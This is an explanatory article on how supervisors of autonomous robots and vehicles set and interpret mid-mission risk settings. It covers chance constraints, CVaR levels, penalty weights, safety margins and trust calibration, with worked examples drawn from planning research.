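# Supervising an autonomous vehicle whose risk setting can be changed during a mission

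## The supervisor, the planner and the risk setting

An autonomous vehicle's planner is the software that chooses its route, speed and actions on the way to a goal. The supervisor, or operator, is the person who sets that goal and then watches without steering continuously. In some vehicles, the supervisor can also change, during a mission, how much danger the planner will accept in exchange for speed, coverage or some other gain. The vehicle's risk posture is this trade between danger and gain, and the risk setting is the control that changes it. The setting can be a number, a named mode or a set of priorities.

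Suppose a four-legged robot is exploring a disused mine while its supervisor works at a laptop near the entrance. The robot reaches a fork where one passage is flat but long and the other is short but crosses a slope of loose rubble. The planner has picked the flat one. The laptop shows a slider for the risk setting and a map on which easy ground is green, dangerous ground is red and the route is a blue line. The battery will last another forty minutes, and the robot still has two chambers to search. If the supervisor moves the slider, the robot will probably cross the rubble. The screen doesn't show why the rubble is orange rather than red, how close the planner already came to choosing it, or what else the robot will do differently after the change.

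The scene is made up, but the number the slider controls is real. In *STEP*, Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) describe navigation software for wheeled and legged robots. They ran it in a Californian cave, a Kentucky mine and the Louisville cavern where DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its underground robotics competition. One value, the "risk level", shifts the whole system's behaviour between aggressive and very conservative. A higher value makes the robot more cautious, though most people would guess the opposite from the name.

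### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control, in its strict sense, as an arrangement in which a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while a computer senses the world and acts on it without waiting for each command. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. How involved the manager must be depends on how capable the staff are.

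There is also a looser sense, in which the computer only turns a command into detailed movements, or raw data into a display, and does not correct itself based on what happens next. The two can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and does everything through the computer in both cases. The robot in the mine fits the strict sense because, when its sensors detect a new rockfall, the planner reroutes without anyone approving the new route.

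Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene where necessary, and learn from the result to plan better. As part of monitoring, the supervisor makes small adjustments at short intervals. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop a task or deal with an emergency, after which the supervisor gives new instructions. What the supervisor learns affects planning only after a long delay.

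A risk slider doesn't fit neatly into this cycle. Moving it looks like a small adjustment, but the effect is closer to a new instruction, because the planner then rates all the ground ahead differently, including ground the supervisor wasn't thinking about.

### Why a trained supervisor still cannot follow the planner

The supervisor of an automated system is in a worse position than a manager of people. Managers don't follow their staff's every thought, but they can usually ask, and they have a fair idea of how people reason. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that the supervisor cannot keep track of everything happening in the system, and might be unable to weigh every relevant factor even with all the information available. Training does not remove these limits.

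The software that Dixit and colleagues describe merges readings from several sensors, accumulates them over a window of time, separates ground from obstacles and estimates the height of the ground. It then rates each cell of the map for hazards including collision, a high step, tipping over, slipping, and a hole from which the sensors get no return. After allowing for its own measurement error, it combines the ratings into a single map of risk. One planner searches that map for a long-range route, and another works out movements that the robot can physically make over a shorter stretch. Because the ratings are combined, the supervisor can't tell from the colour alone whether a cell on the map of the mine is orange because the ground is steep or because the sensors barely covered it. A closer look would fix the poor measurement but not the slope.

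Replanning makes it even harder for the supervisor to understand the vehicle's plan. Zilberstein (2015) points out in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* that in many real tasks, a vehicle could find itself in far too many situations for anyone to compute a complete plan before it starts. Planning and acting therefore have to alternate, and the vehicle acts on a plan that is incomplete and often approximate. The blue line on the screen shows the latest plan, which the planner may replace before the supervisor has understood why the line goes left. The plan can also depend on where the search began. The short-range planner in Dixit and colleagues' system improves on a starting guess and can settle on a solution that is decent but not the best, so they supply it with a library of candidate trajectories, which may include random ones.

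An engineer can look up the formula behind a hand-written hazard rating afterwards, but not behind a learned one. In *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on how people drove a ground vehicle off road by remote control. The network rates terrain using a pre-trained vision model and the last three seconds of the vehicle's own motion, so the same patch of ground can get a different cost depending on how the vehicle reached it. Several branches of the network each propose a map of costs and speeds. These maps are not easy to explain, and no branch has an assigned meaning such as "careful". The system then combines the maps using a single, easily explained number, which comes from a questionnaire and sets how aggressive or cautious the combination is.

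People can apparently work with advice even when they cannot inspect how it was produced. In trials by Meng and colleagues, 15 operators' ratings of their own workload on a standard NASA questionnaire fell from 34.7 to 22.2 when they had the system's recommendations. But those operators were driving and could ignore a bad suggestion immediately, whereas a supervisor who has handed over the steering discovers the problem later.

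Sheridan and Hennessy want a system to provide what the current decision requires and no more, in a form the supervisor can understand. Showing the supervisor everything would not help much. They also want the system to raise an alert when something needs attention, and to suggest options or at least show their likely results. The screen in the mine is poor by that standard because it has a map and a slider but doesn't show the likely result of moving the slider.

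### Goal, autonomy level, risk posture and hard limit

"Let it be bolder" and "give it more freedom" can each mean several different changes to a vehicle. The robot in the mine has all four of the things that need to be distinguished.

| | What it fixes | Example for the robot in the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the vehicle is to achieve | Search the two remaining chambers and return to the entrance |
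| Level of autonomy | Which decisions the vehicle makes without approval | It picks its own route, but waits for approval before leaving radio range |
| Risk posture | How much danger it accepts for speed, coverage or another gain | It crosses loose rubble if that saves ten minutes |
| Hard safety limit | What it must not do at any setting | It never enters a slope steep enough to tip it over |

Levels of autonomy describe how work is divided between person and machine. A widely cited scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) runs from the person doing everything without help to the computer acting without asking anyone. Road vehicles have their own scale, from 0 to 5. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of these scales and describes autonomy in space systems as independent decision-making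 under authority that human operators delegate and limit. These scales don't measure how much risk a robot takes. A robot can propose reckless moves even if it needs approval for each one, or drive very cautiously without ever asking. People who confuse autonomy with risk change the wrong one. For example, a nervous supervisor takes over the steering when a more cautious setting would have been enough, and an impatient one stops checking routes when they only wanted a faster robot.

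Risk posture depends on both the mission and the machine. Space missions may differ in how much chance of failure they can tolerate, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that one way to handle this is to let the operator switch between modes with larger or smaller safety buffers. *STEP* (2021), an earlier paper on the cave robots' software, likewise allows for robots to have different postures depending on their roles. A scout that the team can do without might reasonably take more risk than the robot carrying the radio relay.

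Goal and posture are easy to confuse because a planner tends to handle them in one calculation. Dixit and colleagues' planner, for example, minimises travel time and accumulated risk together, within the limits. The difference becomes clear when the supervisor changes only one of them. If the supervisor sends a robot into a collapsing tunnel, a cautious posture affects how it moves there but does not change the goal.

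A hard limit is supposed to hold at every risk setting. Some vehicles enforce such limits through run-time assurance, a separate layer that blocks dangerous commands from the planner. In Dixit and colleagues' system, the long-range planner may not cross ground with a lethal level of risk. Other risk constraints in the system are softer. The software relaxes them when the short-range planner might otherwise find no solution, and penalises the extra risk in the planner's scoring instead. This is a sensible way to keep a robot moving, but it means those constraints are not guarantees, so a supervisor should check which limits are hard before relying on them.

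Zilberstein says a system has reached a dead end when it can no longer achieve its goal even with human help. A rover with a flat battery and no way to charge it would be at a dead end. NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars has a "safe mode" to avoid this: when it detects certain irregularities, it keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits for instructions. By this definition, the hard limits to set first are those that prevent dead ends by keeping the vehicle where help can still reach it, because they also give the supervisor time to correct a badly chosen risk setting.

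### Trust, reliance and calibration

A supervisor who cannot check each of the planner's decisions has to rely on trust, according to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Hobbs and colleagues also use this definition. For the supervisor in the mine, trust means believing that the planner will do what is needed on ground that nobody has walked.

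Reliance refers to whether the supervisor accepts the planner's decisions or rejects and overrides them. It usually accompanies trust, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it's worth. Hobbs and colleagues report that an operator with far too much to do will often rely on an automated aid that they don't trust. How often a supervisor accepts the planner's routes is therefore an unreliable measure of what the supervisor believes about them.

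Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when it falls short. Calibration matters because, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, and actual trustworthiness doesn't directly affect them. They list "Can I push it a bit further?" among the questions an operator might ask about a system, and a supervisor deciding whether to move the risk slider is asking roughly the same thing.

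Poor calibration can lead a supervisor to rely on automation too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Both words suggest that someone is to blame, which in most cases is not true, so it is clearer to speak of overreliance, accepting the planner's decision when it is likely to be wrong, and underreliance, rejecting it when it is likely to be right. Lee and See give an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

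### Why trust does not carry over between settings

Lee and See treat reliance as a choice between engaging the automation and disengaging it. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real automation can have many modes and people rely on it by degrees. The simplification does not hold for a planner with a risk setting, because changing the setting changes how reliable the planner is.

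*STEP* describes a planner with an adjustable risk level. At a low value, the planner judges a route by its average outcome and disregards outcomes that are unlikely but severe. At a high value, it gives those outcomes weight, which makes fatal events less likely but leaves fewer routes to choose from. Changing the risk level therefore changes the odds that an accepted route ends with the robot overturned, even though the sensors and software stay the same.

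A supervisor who has watched the robot all morning at a cautious setting has learned only how it performs at that setting. If the setting changes, the supervisor needs trust with what Lee and See call high specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes, and low functional specificity when one general impression covers the whole system. It has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Lee and See were writing about automation in general, so applying the idea to risk settings is a small inference. The trials by Meng and colleagues don't settle whether it applies, because their system took each operator's preference from a questionnaire beforehand and the operators did the steering.

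Supervisors also learn slowly from experience at the bolder setting. If each rubble crossing at that setting has an independent 2 per cent chance of toppling the robot, a supervisor who watches twenty crossings will see no accident about two times in three (0.98 to the twentieth power is 0.67). Even if the chance were 10 per cent, twenty clean crossings would happen about one time in eight. A morning without a fall is therefore weak evidence that the bold setting is safe, though it will seem stronger to the supervisor.

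A supervisor who saw the robot fall at a bold setting may make the opposite mistake and keep rejecting its routes after turning it back to a cautious setting, where the routes are sound. The cautious setting can also fail, because it leaves the planner fewer routes. The planner may find none, or may send the robot on a detour that drains the battery before it reaches the last chamber. The same movement of the slider can make the robot better at staying upright and worse at finishing the search, so a supervisor has to know which of the two they are trusting it to do.

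The setting can also change without the supervisor touching it. When a robot is trapped, *STEP* gradually lowers the risk level until the planner finds a way out, and the lower setting makes the robot temporarily accept more risk than anyone chose. If the display doesn't show this change, the supervisor will attribute whatever happens next, good or bad, to the wrong setting.

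## What the risk setting changes inside the planner

Moving the slider in the mine changes a number in the planner's calculations, and the effect on the robot's behavior depends on which number changes. A planner scores candidate plans with a formula called the objective function, which might add up travel time, energy and a measure of danger. It also rejects any plan that breaks a constraint, such as a minimum distance from the walls. A risk setting can change the scoring, the constraints or both.

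| What the setting changes | Example value | The vehicle is more cautious when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable probability of failure | 1% | Lower |
| Level of conditional value-at-risk (how far the planner concentrates on bad outcomes) | 0.9 | Higher |
| Weight on danger in the objective function | 10 | Higher |
| Safety margin | 3 m | Higher |
| Speed limit | 1 m/s | Lower |

Two vehicles can each have a "risk" dial that runs from 0 to 1, with the cautious end on the left in one and on the right in the other. A supervisor who switches between them could easily turn the dial the wrong way.

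### A bound on the probability of failure

A supervisor may want to tell the vehicle to reach its goal but keep the chance of a crash below 1 per cent. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes p-Sulu, a planner that takes such instructions. Its main example is an automated air taxi. The passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, spend some time over a scenic area on the way, and stay out of a no-fly zone and a storm. One version of the request allows a 1 per cent chance of failing to complete the stages of the trip, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering the no-fly zone or the storm. Because a mission can have several bounds, a supervisor with a single slider needs to know which bound the slider changes.

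A rule of this kind is a chance constraint. It requires the vehicle to stay within all the limits on a stated list with a probability of at least 1 − Δ, where Δ is the bound the user chose. The planner looks for the plan that best meets its objective while satisfying this constraint. The user usually can't set the bound to zero, because there is nearly always a small chance that a gust will push the aircraft off any path.

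Planners that ignore uncertainty perform badly because the shortest route usually runs along the edge of an obstacle. Ono and colleagues tested one such planner, Sulu, which p-Sulu extends, on a course with several obstacles. Sulu's path left no gap between the vehicle and the obstacles, and in simulation it had a 94.1 per cent chance of collision.

The planner turns the bound into a path by working out a clearance. Suppose the mine robot's true position differs from its planned position by an error with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). To keep the chance of hitting one wall at 1 per cent, the planner needs the distance that the error exceeds, in the direction of the wall, only one time in a hundred. For a normal distribution this is 2.33 standard deviations, so the planned path has to stay 2.33 m from the wall. The general rule is:

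clearance = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error towards the obstacle, δ is the permitted probability of hitting it, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The planner can then search for a route as if there were no uncertainty and every wall were 2.33 m thicker.

With ten obstacles, the same 1 per cent has to cover all of them. The chance of hitting at least one obstacle is at most the sum of the separate chances (Boole's inequality), so the planner stays within the bound if it gives each obstacle an allowance and the ten allowances add up to no more than 1 per cent. An even split gives each obstacle 0.1 per cent, which requires a clearance of 3.09 m. In a passage 5 m wide, a clearance of 2.33 m from each wall leaves a strip 34 cm wide for the planned path, but a clearance of 3.09 m leaves no room. The additional obstacles elsewhere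 on the route have therefore closed the passage, even though the supervisor hasn't changed the setting.

In practice the allowances must cover more than this, because p-Sulu plans in discrete time steps and counts each wall again at every step. The error also tends to grow along the route, so the same allowance requires more clearance late in a plan than at the start. The vehicle's course corrections slow this growth, and p-Sulu can take them into account to use narrower margins for the same bound.

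### Why an uneven split does better

Ono and colleagues use the example of a racing driver to explain the better way to divide the bound, which they call risk allocation. The driver wants the fastest lap but must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 per cent. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver keeps well away from the wall on the straights and takes nearly all of the permitted risk at the corners.

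Dividing the risk unevenly works because very large errors are so rare on a bell curve that a little extra distance removes most of an already small risk. Suppose only two of the ten obstacles in the mine are near the robot's preferred route, and the other eight are in open ground. The planner could allow a risk of 0.48 per cent for each of the two and 0.005 per cent for each of the eight, which still adds up to 1 per cent. The clearance at the two obstacles near the route falls from 3.09 m to 2.59 m. At the other eight it rises to 3.89 m, which doesn't change the route if the robot was never going near them.

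Ono and colleagues measured the difference by simulating a vehicle crossing a square with a randomly placed rectangular obstacle 100 times, with a bound of 1 per cent on the probability of failure. With an even split, the actual probability of failure averaged 0.02 per cent, so the vehicle was much more cautious than the user had asked it to be. When the planner chose the split itself, the probability of failure rose to 0.95 per cent. The quantity that the planner minimises when choosing a path fell by about 7 per cent on average, from 0.726 to 0.672, and was lower in all 100 runs. However, computing time rose from under half a second to 25 seconds.

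Researchers have since looked for the same saving in other ways. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) apply their method to a spacecraft that must stay inside a cone-shaped region as it approaches another spacecraft. The method starts with an initial division of the bound, finds the best plan for it, and compares each allowance with the risk the plan actually takes at that point. Where the plan uses less than its allowance, the method moves some of that allowance to places where the limit constrains the plan. It repeats this until the cost stops falling.

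*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson, 2022) describes a planner that grows a tree of random candidate paths and allocates risk after generating each path instead of before. The planner calculates the smallest risk allowance that each obstacle needs at each step, and accepts the path if the total is within the risk bound. The paper proves that this test accepts every path that would pass if the bound were split evenly, and some that would not.

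Pilipovsky and Tsiotras also use a theorem showing that increasing any of the allowances never worsens the best plan's score, so a looser bound always scores at least as well as a tighter one. If the screen shows the supervisor only time and energy, accepting more risk will always appear to improve the plan or leave it no worse.

Tightening the bound doesn't have to raise a plan's cost much, though. On three simulated air-taxi flights, p-Sulu's plans had costs 11 to 14 per cent higher than Sulu's, but the chance of entering a no-fly zone fell from between 23 and 37 per cent to under 0.003 per cent. p-Sulu took 1 to 6.5 minutes to plan each flight, so Ono and colleagues intended it for use before take-off.

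### A level of conditional value-at-risk

A chance constraint counts failures without regard to how bad they are. If the list of failures includes touching a wall, then a scrape and a crash that wrecks the robot count the same. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account. It is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, and the level α fixes the size of that share. At level 0.9, the planner averages over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. At level 0 it averages over all of them, which gives the ordinary mean. The formula that Dixit and colleagues use for their cave robots is equivalent to:

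CVaR at level α = the minimum, over all values of z, of z + E[max(R − z, 0)] / (1 − α)

R is the uncertain cost, and E is the average over all outcomes. The number z is a cut-off between ordinary and bad outcomes, and the minimum occurs when a share 1 − α of the outcomes lies beyond z.

In this example, the flat passage at the fork in the mine, route A, always costs 10. The rubble, route B, costs 6 with probability 0.95 and 40 with probability 0.05, when the robot slips and has to struggle free. The mean cost of B is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 40 = 7.7, so a planner that uses the mean takes the rubble. At level 0.9, the planner uses the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. For B, half of these are slips and half are normal crossings, so the average is 23. This is more than 10, so the planner takes the flat passage.

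For any level up to 0.95, the CVaR of route B is 6 + 1.7/(1 − α), which gives the following values:

| Level α | CVaR of route A | CVaR of route B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.7 | B |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.4 | B |
| 0.575 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10.25 | A |
| 0.9 | 10 | 23 | A |
| 0.95 | 10 | 40 | A |

A supervisor who moves the slider from 0 to 0.5 sees no change and might conclude that the slider is broken or has no effect on the planner. Moving it from 0.55 to 0.6 sends the robot down a different passage, and moving it any higher changes nothing further. Although the slider moves smoothly, the risk on the chosen route takes only two values, a 5 per cent chance of a slip or none.

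The switching point depends on how severe a slip is. If the penalty for a slip were 80 instead of 40, the planner would abandon the rubble at level 0.075 rather than 0.575. A chance constraint that allowed a 5 per cent probability of slipping would give the same result in both cases.

Planners that don't use CVaR can also change route suddenly. Ono and colleagues tested p-Sulu in a room where it could pass an obstacle through a narrow gap on one side or take a longer route around the other. With a risk bound of 10 per cent, the planner went through the gap at a cost of 1.21. At 1 per cent it took the longer route, and the cost tripled to 3.64. Tightening the bound by another factor of ten, to 0.1 per cent, raised the cost only to 3.84, because the vehicle was already going the long way. The supervisor can't tell from the risk settings alone which of these steps will raise the cost most.

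### How the cave robots use the level

Dixit and colleagues assume that the hazard rating of each patch of ground follows a normal distribution, because their software has to work in real time. The CVaR is then the mean rating plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple depends only on the level and is about 0.2 at level 0.1, 0.8 at 0.5, 1.8 at 0.9 and 2.1 at 0.95.

Raising the level on these robots makes the planner give more weight to uncertainty. Suppose, with made-up ratings, that one patch is a slope the sensors have measured clearly, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another is ground they have barely covered, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20. At level 0.1 the slope rates 0.31 and the poorly measured ground 0.24, so the planner chooses the poorly measured ground. At level 0.9 the ratings are 0.39 and 0.55, so it chooses the slope.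 The robot is now more likely to climb a known slope to avoid poorly measured ground, which would puzzle a supervisor who thinks "cautious" means "keeps to flat ground".

Uncertainty in the ratings generally increases with distance. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot with 10 cm of clearance under its belly. To detect a 10 cm step from 100 m away, it would have to measure its orientation to within 0.06 degrees, which may be impossible. So when the risk level is set high, distant ground is rated worse than it is, and its rating often improves as the robot gets closer. In an abandoned Los Angeles subway, the researchers mapped the same spot at risk levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Ratings were high where sensor coverage was poor, and they fell once the robot had come closer and collected more data.

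The long-range planner works out the CVaR for each step of the route and adds the results, which treats every step as if it will turn out badly. A level of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the robot plans for the worst tenth of missions. It also does not mean that the robot has a 90 per cent chance of staying upright, because the rating combines several hazards into one score. If 25 steps each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their errors are independent, the planner at level 0.9 adds 4.4 to the route's mean cost, while the CVaR of the route as a whole would add only 0.9. The planner is therefore more cautious about long routes than it would be if it applied the same level to the whole route, unless the errors at all the steps rise and fall together.

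The evidence that the level changes the robot's behaviour as intended comes mostly from simulation. Dixit and colleagues ran 50 simulations on random maps, with a goal 8 m away. At a level of 0.05 the planner usually chose shorter paths, and at 0.95 it made long detours through ground rated less risky. Levels between these gave intermediate results. The simulated robot had perfect information about its position and followed its path exactly, and the hazards were random numbers assigned to squares on a grid. The test therefore confirms that raising the level makes the planner accept longer paths to reduce rated risk, but it doesn't measure how many fewer robots would fall over at 0.95.

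The field trials don't fill that gap, because they don't compare results at different risk levels. Dixit and colleagues use them to show that the whole system works. In the DARPA final, the robots got through narrow corridors, a mock earthquake-damaged warehouse, a cave opening that people would have to crawl through, and loose rock. Their claim that a single value takes the robot from aggressive to very conservative is well supported for planned routes, but the evidence for its effect on accidents is much weaker.

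### Weights in the objective function

Many planners include danger in the objective function with a weight, or add a fixed penalty for failure, instead of using a bound or a CVaR level. A risk setting on such a planner changes the weight or the penalty. The mathematics gives some reason for caution about letting operators choose these weights themselves, though that decision is also partly about how to design the controls.

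If the penalty for failure is c points and the safer route scores d points worse than the risky one, the planner will accept any probability of failure up to d/c. With a penalty of 10, it will take a 5 per cent risk to avoid a detour that scores 0.5 points worse, and a 30 per cent risk to avoid one that scores 3 points worse. The risk the planner accepts therefore depends on the terrain as well as the penalty.

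Ono and colleagues tested this with a planner that penalized entering an obstacle. As before, they placed the obstacle at random 100 times.

| Penalty | Lowest probability of failure | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.2% |

With a penalty of 1, the planner drove straight through the obstacle every time, because crashing scored better than going around. With a penalty of 10, it sometimes went around the obstacle and sometimes planned a path through it, depending only on where the obstacle was. A supervisor who had watched it avoid obstacles all morning at this setting would have had no warning that it might hit the next one. A penalty of 100 eliminated the planned collisions, but the risk still varied by a factor of more than ten between layouts.

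This comparison favours p-Sulu, as one would expect from its designers, but Ono and colleagues accept that the penalty method suits a user who cares more about the cost of failure than its probability. If a scout robot has a known price and nobody will get hurt, a penalty equal to that price is a sensible instruction. A penalty is a poor way to express "no more than a 1 per cent chance" of failure, because the penalty that corresponds to that limit varies from one situation to another.

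A planner can also have both weights and a separate risk level. Dixit and colleagues' planner has a fixed weight that balances distance against risk, and further weights that determine how much each hazard contributes to the combined rating. Changing the risk level does not change any of these weights. If the engineers have given slipping too little weight, a cautious setting will not correct it, and the robot will still cross wet rock while avoiding other hazards.

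### Safety margins and speed limits

A setting can also act directly on distances and speeds, as in the spacecraft modes with larger or smaller safety buffers that Hobbs and colleagues mention. This kind of setting is easy for the supervisor to picture, because anyone can understand "stay 3 m from the walls" and see on a map whether the robot is doing so.

The risk that a fixed margin allows changes with the uncertainty in the robot's position. With a position error of 1 m standard deviation, a 3 m margin leaves about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the wall. If dust or a featureless tunnel raises the error to 1.5 m, the chance is 2.3 per cent, and at 2 m it is 6.7 per cent. A planner with a chance constraint would widen the margin to keep the risk the same, provided it detected the larger error. With a fixed margin, the supervisor has to notice the larger error and widen the margin.

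Dixit and colleagues' system has both kinds of limit. It treats any ground whose CVaR exceeds a threshold as an obstacle, so raising the risk level makes more of the map impassable even if the threshold stays the same. It also limits speed according to the risk of the ground, to reduce the damage from a collision. The published formula makes the speed limit rise with risk, which contradicts that purpose and is probably an error. The hazard ratings do not depend on speed. If the supervisor slows the robot down, it may well become safer, but the map will not show the ground as less hazardous and the planner will not consider a rougher route.

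Like the risk level, the threshold can change without the supervisor's input. If the robot stays stuck on ground that it rates as lethal, a recovery routine relaxes the threshold a little at a time until the robot can get out. The supervisor should know before the mission that the ban on lethal ground has this exception.

### When the stated bound and the true risk differ

Of all the settings, a bound on the probability of failure looks most like a guarantee. Ono and colleagues tested p-Sulu's bound at three levels, with ten million simulated runs for each. The vehicle hit an obstacle in 9.53 per cent of runs when the bound was 10 per cent, in 0.0964 per cent when it was 0.1 per cent, and in 0.00095 per cent when it was 0.001 per cent. Each failure rate was just under the bound, and these results show that the planner's mathematics is sound. But the simulated errors came from the same model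 of uncertainty that the planner had used, so the test could not show what happens when that model is wrong.

A modest underestimate of the position error is enough to break the risk bound. If the engineers think the error has a standard deviation of 1 m and it is really 1.5 m, a clearance of 2.33 m gives a 6 per cent risk, but the screen would still show the intended 1 per cent.

The required clearance depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as its spread. p-Sulu assumes a normal distribution, in which large errors are very rare. A robot that mistakes one tunnel junction for another can have an error of many metres, and its errors do not follow a normal distribution. Ekenberg and colleagues drop the assumption and require the risk bound to hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance. The clearance then becomes σ × √((1 − δ)/δ), which for a 1 per cent bound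 and a 1 m standard deviation is 9.95 m, compared with 2.33 m under the normal assumption. By the same formula, a clearance of 2.33 m could carry a risk of up to 16 per cent under the least favourable distribution.

A robot that had to stay 10 m from every wall could not explore a mine. Most real errors also follow distributions much less extreme than the worst case, so the true risk at 2.33 m is probably far closer to 1 per cent than to 16 per cent. Still, the designer's choice of the normal curve affects risk more than most movements of the slider do, and the supervisor usually cannot see that choice.

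The choice of algorithm can matter just as much. In the tests with a random obstacle, Ono and colleagues also ran a method that checks the bound against 100 random samples of what might happen. Its paths scored best on the planner's objective, but it failed 12.4 per cent of the time when the bound was 1 per cent, because 100 samples are too few to measure a risk that small. The lowest actual probability of failure under the same bound was 0.02 per cent, with an even split.

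A risk bound covers only the failures the planner accounts for. Dixit and colleagues' system does not predict moving obstacles, so its ratings leave out falling debris and rubble that shifts under the robot's feet. p-Sulu checks that the vehicle is clear of obstacles at each time step but not in between, and one of its published paths appears to cut across an obstacle for this reason. Ono and colleagues note that tightening the constraints further is a known fix. A supervisor who reads "1 per cent" should still ask which failures that figure covers and how often the planner checks for them.

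They should also ask how long the bound lasts. If each leg of a mission has its own 1 per cent bound and the mission has 20 independent legs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. To keep the whole mission to 1 per cent, each leg could have only about 0.05 per cent, and the clearance would grow from 2.33 m to 3.29 m. A 1 per cent bound could reasonably apply to each leg or to the whole mission, and sliders are rarely labelled to show which. Changing the bound halfway through complicates this further, because the vehicle has already used part of the original allowance. As with the clean rubble crossings, experience won't quickly show which bound applies.

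### Learned planners with no risk number

p-Sulu and the cave robots' software come from a period when engineers wrote the planner's objective and constraints by hand, so there was an obvious place to attach a risk setting. A planner that learns to drive from experience may have no such place. Its caution comes from the examples or rewards that it had in training, and spreads across a very large number of learned values. No one can turn it up or down during a mission without adding something else.

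One approach is to represent the risk setting as a number where the system's learned components are combined. Meng and colleagues' off-road system does this with a number taken from the driver's questionnaire. This setting has a clear place in the software, but it does not correspond to a probability of failure.

Another option is to leave the learned planner alone and put the caution in a separate layer. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car. The car's driving policy learns by trial and error, with penalties for safety violations and human takeovers. The system continuously computes a risk score from three warning signs: the car isn't following the curve it planned, a collision is close, or the laser sensor's readings look abnormal. The policy's command goes straight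 to the car unless the score passes a threshold. The system then mixes in a safer command, such as a lower speed or a bias towards braking, and gives it more weight as the risk rises. A human can override the result at any time.

In one driving simulator, the car completed 85 per cent of its test drives. It completed 80 per cent when an attacker faked an obstacle in the laser readings, and 68 per cent when the attacker tampered with the steering and acceleration commands. In a second simulator, where it had much less training, it completed 41 per cent. These simulation results measure how well the car copes with faults and attacks, not how it behaves at different risk settings.

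A designer adding a risk setting to this car would probably attach it to the threshold, since a lower threshold would bring in the safer commands earlier. But the supervisor could not read the threshold as a probability, even though Wasif and colleagues describe the score as the probability that at least one warning sign indicates danger. The score is 1 minus the product of (1 − weight × warning) over the three signs, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, one warning sign at its maximum gives a score of only 0.33, and all three at their maximum give 0.70. With those weights, a threshold of 0.75 would switch the safety layer off because the score could never reach it, but a reader who saw only the number could take it for a cautious setting or a bold one.

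The separate layer makes it easier for the supervisor to find out afterwards why the car slowed down, because the system records which safer command it used and how much influence that command had. It is still as hard as before to find out why the learned policy commanded a higher speed, and changing that tendency would mean retraining the policy with different penalties.

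## Choosing which controls to give the supervisor

The supervisor in the mine has a slider, but the robot's designers could instead have offered a few named modes, a list of priorities, a menu of ready-made manoeuvres, or direct access to the planner's limits. The supervisor can move a slider in a second but can specify very little with it. Editing the limits lets them specify almost anything, but it takes time and some understanding of the planner. The right choice depends on how quickly the supervisor has to act and how much information they have that the planner lacks.

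### One dial or a few named modes

A dial is quick to use, and the supervisor doesn't need to know how the planner weighs one danger against another. But most movements of the dial may change nothing while one changes the whole route, as at the fork in the mine. *MOAR Planner* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that plans drone inspection flights and takes separate risk levels for hazards such as wind and poor satellite positioning. When the researchers varied the wind level and kept the others at zero, the planner switched at about 0.5 from short routes to routes that stayed well away from obstacles. A dial on this planner would work almost like a switch, so two named modes would describe its behavior better.

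Some fielded systems use named modes. Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, has two, and some cars offer named driving profiles. Engineers can test each mode thoroughly, and a supervisor can get to know the vehicle in each one. A slider can be set to a value, such as 0.63, at which quite possibly nobody has ever watched the vehicle work.

Mode names are vague. In *Drive My Way* (2026), people rated from 0 to 10 how well a car's driving matched an instruction such as "aggressive". One system's scores for "aggressive" in one scenario ranged from 7.2 to 9.3. A mode called "bold" needs a description beside it, such as "crosses loose rubble, keeps 1 m from walls".

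### Setting a deadline instead of a risk level

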